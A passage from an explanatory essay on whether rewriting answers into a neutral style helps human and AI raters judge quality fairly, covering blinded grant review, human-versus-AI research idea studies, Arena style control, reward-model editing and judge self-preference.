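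The choice of clips matters too. Finalists in a major competition all play very well, so a few seconds of sound may do little to distinguish them, while a jury hears a whole programme. Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner reproduced Tsay's effect in 2018, but their paper's title calls such judgments "replicable effects with limited interpretability". The experiments are good evidence that people can use musicians' movements to predict a jury's choice, but they do not show that sight generally outweighs sound, or that juries would choose better musicians behind a screen.

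### Broad and narrow words in grant proposals

The wording of a proposal can still distinguish groups of applicants after their names are hidden. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied 6,794 research proposals that life scientists in the United States submitted to the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers did not see who had written the proposals but still gave women's significantly lower scores than men's.

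The gap remained when Kolev and colleagues compared proposals on similar topics and accounted for the applicants' publications, their earlier applications and the characteristics of the reviewers. In their titles and descriptions, women used more "narrow" words, which are specific to a topic, and fewer "broad" words, which appear across many topics. Reviewers tended to give lower scores to proposals with narrow words and higher scores to those with broad ones.

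Controlling for word choice shrank the gap between women and men by more than half, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Kolev and colleagues describe the gap as "fully mediated" by the text, which is too strong, because a nonsignificant result does not rule out a smaller gap.

The analysis also can't show that the words caused the scores, because nobody rewrote a proposal and sent it to new reviewers, as the essay researchers did with essays. Word choice can reflect the research itself. A scientist who uses narrow terms may be proposing a narrower project, and a reviewer could reasonably prefer one with wider uses. Controlling for broad topics such as malaria or HIV, or even for finer categories, does not remove every such difference.

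Reviewers nevertheless seem to have given broad words too much credit. Kolev and colleagues followed the applicants' later publications and NIH grants, and found that those who had used more of the broad words did no better, and in some cases did slightly worse. Publications and grants are imperfect measures, however, because they depend on other reviewers, who may have their own tastes.

Among applicants the foundation turned down, women later achieved less than men, but among those it funded, women did at least as well as men and did better at winning NIH grants. Kolev and colleagues conclude that funding helped women more. Selection could explain part of this difference. If women's wording lowered their scores, those who won funding anyway may have had unusually strong ideas, just as the women trombonists who reached French auditions may have been unusually good players.

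A foundation would have trouble removing the difference in wording fairly. As with vague model answers, a rewriter can't supply specifics that a broadly worded proposal lacks, so giving all proposals a common style would mean removing detail from the narrowly worded ones. Women's proposals would no longer stand out for their narrow words, but reviewers would lose specific information that women were more likely to have provided.

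## Model answers with their presentation removed or adjusted for

Typists copying essays only had to reproduce the words, but their mistakes still lowered scores. A language model that rewrites an answer in a plain style has to find new words for the claims it keeps, so it has many more chances to change them. One team comparing human and AI research ideas dealt with this problem before asking experts to judge the results.

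### One style for human and AI research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested whether a language model could come up with research ideas as good as those of experts. For the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and Si picked a third set by hand from the agent's output. Then 79 researchers scored the proposals without knowing where they came from.

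The team worried that people might write in a more engaging, informal tone or signal quality in other subtle ways. To limit this, they gave the human writers and the agent the same worked example and the same template, with sections such as the problem, method and experiments. A language model then edited every proposal into a single style.

Its instructions were long and mostly restrictive. It could change wording, punctuation, capitalization, line breaks and bullet points, and it had to replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's. It had to preserve the exact meaning and keep every section, example, clarification and data source. But it also had to replace any mention of an older Claude or Llama model with the latest version. There was a case for this, since an outdated model name could have made a proposal look stale or hinted at who wrote it. But it altered the content,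 because the proposed experiment would then use a different model.

To check the editing, Si and colleagues ran a small test in which experts tried to tell the edited AI proposals from the human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Si also read every human proposal to confirm that no content had been lost.

Both checks have limits. A small test cannot rule out some ability to tell the proposals apart. With 20 judgments, for example, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. Si's reading covered only the human proposals, so it would not have caught a detail that the editing model dropped from an AI proposal. The editing also left a large difference in length, with human proposals averaging 902 words and the agent's 1,186. A rewriter that has to keep all the content can do little to reduce that difference.

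These were the average scores, from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. Most of the other differences were not significant in all three analyses.

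The experiment cannot show how the editing affected these scores, because all three sets were edited. If the experts' own writing was more engaging, the common style removed that advantage, and the AI ideas might have had a smaller lead without the editing. Testing this would have required another group of reviewers to score the unedited proposals.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

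A proposal can sound good in any style and still fail when someone carries it out. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, assigned at random within their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI agent.

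| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but there were so few projects that this difference was not significant when each idea counted once.

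Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0 as proposals, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. The follow-up therefore happened to include AI ideas that scored above average and human ideas that scored below it. The AI ideas' effectiveness fell 1.8 points more than the human ideas' did. If the follow-up ideas' initial scores differed from the averages only because of chance variation in reviewers' scoring, that would explain up to about 0.8 of those points, and the remaining point would still be a large difference.

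The first reviewers judged proposals that had been edited into a uniform style, as neutralization would require, and they still favoured ideas that turned out no better. The editing removed differences of tone and layout but could not show reviewers whether a method would work. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

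### How a rewrite changes the content

A rewriter can change an answer's content. It might drop a caveat that reads like padding, or make a claim sound more or less certain than it was. If an answer contains the false claim that boiling removes lead from water, a language model could also correct the error while tidying the prose, and the rater would then be judging the rewriter's knowledge.

Developers need a rule for which changes to allow. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words but strongly penalized subtle shifts of fact, changes in implied intent and unsupported inferences. This is a sensible standard for neutralization too, but someone has to apply it with the original at hand, because a rater who sees only the plain version cannot tell that a caveat is missing.

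The plain style may also be the rewriter's own. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite 300 personal stories. One prompt was for an improved version, another was for an improved version that preserved the author's voice, and the third was only "Please rewrite the following story." Van Nuenen then measured 13 features of the style.

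All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction. Contractions, first-person pronouns and common function words became rarer, while the vocabulary became more varied and the words longer. This happened even when the prompt did not ask for an improvement. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them. The request worked well to stop the models from adding flourishes, but less well to stop them from removing things.

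None of these prompts asked for a neutral style, and a detailed instruction might work better. But the results suggest that a developer who asks for plain text could get more formal and polished text instead. The rewriter would leave an answer that already resembled its own style almost unchanged but edit a chatty one much more heavily, with more opportunities for error.

Van Nuenen also checked whether the rewrites kept the stories' meaning, using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across the models, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the form.

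Such a check is too coarse for model answers. In the same study, the rewrites contained fewer words such as "because" and more abstract summary, so compressed interpretation had replaced explicit reasoning. A rater may need that reasoning to spot a mistake in an answer to a factual question. A similarity score can also stay high when a one-word change makes an answer dangerous, such as deleting the "not" from "boiling does not remove lead".

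A stricter check would list the claims in the original and look for each one in the rewrite, then do the reverse to catch additions. Each claim would have to include its conditions and stated certainty. A language model could do most of this work, but if the same model wrote the rewrite, it might miss its own mistakes.

### Why stated doubt is hard to neutralize

Words such as "probably" are part of an answer's tone, but they also tell the reader how likely a claim is to be true.

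Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each gets 70 right. The first states every answer flatly. The second states 60 answers flatly and gets 54 of them right, then marks the other 40 as uncertain and gets 16 of those right. A user of the second model knows that the flat answers are right 90% of the time and that the others need checking. If a rewriter deletes the expressions of doubt, raters will see two equally accurate models and have no reason to prefer the more useful one. If developers then train on those votes, the training won't reward a model for expressing doubt.

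Keeping the original wording has the opposite problem, because a model that wrote "I'm absolutely certain" about everything would still have an unearned advantage.

As a compromise, the rewriter could standardize expressions of confidence, changing both "I'd bet on it" and "most likely" to the same phrase, perhaps "likely", and "I'm not sure, but" to "uncertain". Raters would then see the level of confidence stated in each answer without the rhetoric. To judge whether that confidence was justified, they would usually still need many answers from the same model. The rewriter would also have to guess at some meanings, because "I think" can express doubt or politeness.

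Some methods for correcting reward models treat both confidence and hedging as surface features. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the unwanted effect as a preference for assertive or cautious language regardless of how good the answer is. But a program that detects hedging from the text cannot determine whether the doubt was warranted.

### Rewriting twice

Researchers who want to measure the effect of a style face a version of the same problem. If they compare an original answer with its rewrite, they measure the change of style together with everything else the rewriter altered. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel much of the second part. They rewrite the answer to change one feature, then rewrite the result to change the feature back, and compare the two rewrites:

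one rewrite: effect = score(original with the feature) − score(rewrite without it)

two rewrites: effect = score(second rewrite, with the feature restored) − score(first rewrite, without it)

Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriter, so any habit of the rewriter's affects both.

Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on film reviews, after adding typing errors to the ones that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but typing errors should. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that the first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse, and told it to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typing errors. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score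 by two points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Neutralization could easily violate the first assumption. For example, if a rewriter drops caveats only when told to sound confident, the loss becomes part of the measured effect of confidence. The loss would cancel if the rewriter dropped caveats when making an answer plainer and added none back when making it more elaborate.

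Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models rather than to people. They found that length affected scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. Longer answers had scored better partly because they also differed in other ways.

Rewriting twice corrects an average but does not repair the damage to individual answers. In the film example, both rewrites have lost the original's typing errors, so neither shows how the writer spelled. A developer who needs a fair vote on what a model wrote still needs a faithful rewrite. The technique is more useful for a trial of neutralization, where it could separate the effect of the plain style from the harm done by the rewriter.

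### People's reactions to added style

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to build the pairs for their study of length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o first exaggerated one feature in an answer, then rewrote the result to tone it down. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers, and a majority vote decided each comparison. Paid participants judged four features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because its questions needed expert knowledge.

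These are the shares of pairs in which people and reward models preferred the version with more of the feature:

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People preferred structured answers and reward models scored them higher, but people usually rejected longer versions and versions with more jargon. The samples are small. People chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, so the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. People split roughly evenly on flattery, while three language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in about 39% of pairs.

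These raters therefore did not favor every kind of polish. Neutralizing jargon would have made an answer more appealing to them, while removing lists would have made it much less appealing.

The exact instructions matter for interpreting the numbers. In the prompt for adding jargon, the researchers asked for language suited to "a technically proficient audience", but the people judging were not necessarily technical and may have rejected text they could not follow. In the prompt for length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is hardly possible without adding information or repetition. The paper's appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This may be a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the supposedly unstructured versions may not have been what the researchers intended.

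These experiments provide little direct evidence on neutralization. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people two styles of the same answer, which draws attention to the style, and the experts who compared research ideas saw only the edited versions. Neither study had people choose between two different answers both before and after a neutral rewrite, with an independent record of which answer was better. Without such a record, a change in votes would show that the rewrite had an effect but not whether raters had become more accurate.

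### Adjusting the ranking instead of the answers

Style control avoids the rewriter altogether. Arena's researchers explained their version in a post from August 2024, *Does style matter?* They add four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in headings) + β₃ × (difference in lists) + β₄ × (difference in bold type)

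The scores a and b are the strengths of the two models, and each β measures how much a style feature helps an answer across all the votes. The regression estimates the scores and the β values together, but the adjusted ranking uses only the scores, which are meant to show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

When Arena first made this adjustment, length mattered far more than the other features. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

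The regression estimates how much length helps a model win votes, but not why. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time and writes longer answers, and that a length difference of this size generally adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. Subtracting the full 0.3 lowers X's expected win rate to 53%. But if two-thirds of the benefit of length comes from useful detail, only 0.1 should be subtracted, which gives 58%, and style control has penalized X for being informative. A rewriter that preserved the detail would avoid this problem, although X's neutral answer would still be longer.

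The regression also can't adjust for style features it doesn't measure. Flattery and a confident tone are harder to count than headings, and if a model uses them often, their benefit ends up in the model's score.

Ordinary votes can be misleading about a style. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 21% of the time. Different people judged different answers in the two cases, and GPT-4o may have added more jargon than models normally use. But the gap is what one would expect if answers with jargon tended to be better in other ways. A regression that measured jargon but not those other qualities would get the direction of jargon's effect wrong.

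Style control corrects a ranking but doesn't change the votes. A vote for a polished wrong answer remains in the dataset, and a reward model trained on it in the usual way will reward the polish. But style control cannot damage an answer, it needs few resources, and anyone can redo it with different features if the votes and answers are public, as would be possible with the French government's data. Termignon and colleagues also rank models with a Bradley–Terry model, and recommend treating the positions as indicative rather than definitive.

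### Votes for the shorter, plainer answer

Raters sometimes prefer the less elaborate answer. From a public set of 140,000 Arena comparisons, Liu and colleagues extracted 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. They then scored both answers with five reward models. On average, the models gave the voter's choice the higher score in only 32.8% of pairs, with individual models ranging from 20% to 51%.

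The researchers selected the pairs for this outcome, so the 1,000 cases do not show how often people prefer plainer answers. The selection also makes the reward models look worse than they are. If people choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time, a good reward model should always predict that they will choose the longer one, and it will be wrong on every such pair in this set. It is also unknown whether the voters were right. Still, the pairs show that a reward model can fail to learn a preference for brevity even where people clearly expressed one.

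Liu and colleagues responded by editing the reward models, which is a further alternative to changing the answers. A reward model of this kind represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from a list of weights, w. The researchers estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature such as length increases. They then reduce the weight along that direction:

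new w = w − λ × (w·C ÷ C·C) × C

If λ is 1, moving along C no longer affects the score. Smaller values remove part of the effect. The researchers choose λ for each feature so that the edited model's accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount.

Combining edits for several features raised average agreement on the 1,000 pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%. Training a language model with an edited reward model also produced shorter answers than training with the original. Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote 274 words per answer before training, 331 after training with the original and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.5 out of 10 with the edited version and 4.3 with the original. With a second small model, the answers again became shorter and their quality stayed the same.

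This method has the same weakness as style control. If useful detail tends to move h in the same direction as length, the edit also removes some of the reward for detail.

### Restyling answers for judge models

Some language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving the answers a common style reduces this self-preference.

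A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better. To allow for this, the researchers measured self-preference as the difference between how often a judge chose its own answers and how often a panel of other models chose them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers 52.3% of the time and the panel chose them 54.5% of the time, so by this measure the judge did not favor itself. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of a sample of 100 pairs.

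Chen and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. They used an "attractive" style and a humorous one rather than a neutral one. These were some of the results, in percentage points of self-preference:

| Judge | Style of the rewrite | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
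| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell in every case but did not disappear. The changes for the two large models are tiny. With 500 questions, a fall from 2.0 to 1.2 points is about four answers. The result for the smallest Llama model is much more convincing.

The remaining effect may be due to content. A model that has learned a false claim is likely to repeat it when answering and accept it when judging, even after another model rewords it. The judges may also have responded to traces of their own style, since classifiers can still recognize a model's answers after paraphrasing. Some of the improvement could have come from changes in content, because the researchers checked whether rewriting preserved content only by plotting numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting and seeing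 that they overlapped.

Restyling did little to help judge models that had trouble with the reasoning itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined how well language models mark school students' solutions to math problems. Students write less tidily than models, so untidiness might have explained the judges' mistakes. The researchers took 72 solutions on which a judge had been wrong by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them and gave exactly the right mark to only two. Some of the eight improvements might have occurred if the judge had marked the original solutions again, because the researchers had picked its worst errors.

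### How faithful a rewrite has to be

In the earlier example with polish, a perfect rewrite helped if the worse answer was more polished in more than about 40% of pairs. A real rewriter will leave in some of the polish and remove some of the difference in quality. It might drop a detail that made one answer better or fix a mistake that made the other worse.

Suppose the rewriter reduces the quality gap from 1 to 0.7 and the polish bonus from 0.8 to 0.2, while the reading noise stays at 1. When polish favours the worse answer, the effective gap is 0.5 and the rater is right 64% of the time, up from 56% with the original answers. When polish favours the better answer, the effective gap is 0.9 and the rater is right 74% of the time, down from 90%.

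The rewrite now raises overall accuracy only if the worse answer is more polished in more than 66% of pairs. If polish is unrelated to quality, the rewrite lowers overall accuracy from 73% to 69%.

The result depends mostly on how much of the quality gap survives. In this table, a quarter of the polish always remains:

| Quality gap kept | Right when polish favours the worse answer | Right when polish favours the better answer | Rewriting pays if polish favours the worse answer in more than |
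|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 80% | 38% of pairs |
| 90% | 69% | 78% | 47% of pairs |
| 80% | 66% | 76% | 56% of pairs |
| 70% | 64% | 74% | 66% of pairs |

If polish is unrelated to quality, the rewriter has to keep about 86% of the quality gap between two answers to leave accuracy unchanged. This figure is illustrative, but a developer could estimate the real share by having experts score the same pairs of answers before and after rewriting, with enough time to check every claim. A general similarity score would be a poor substitute, because a rewrite can preserve nearly everything in both answers and still lose the one detail that made one of them better.
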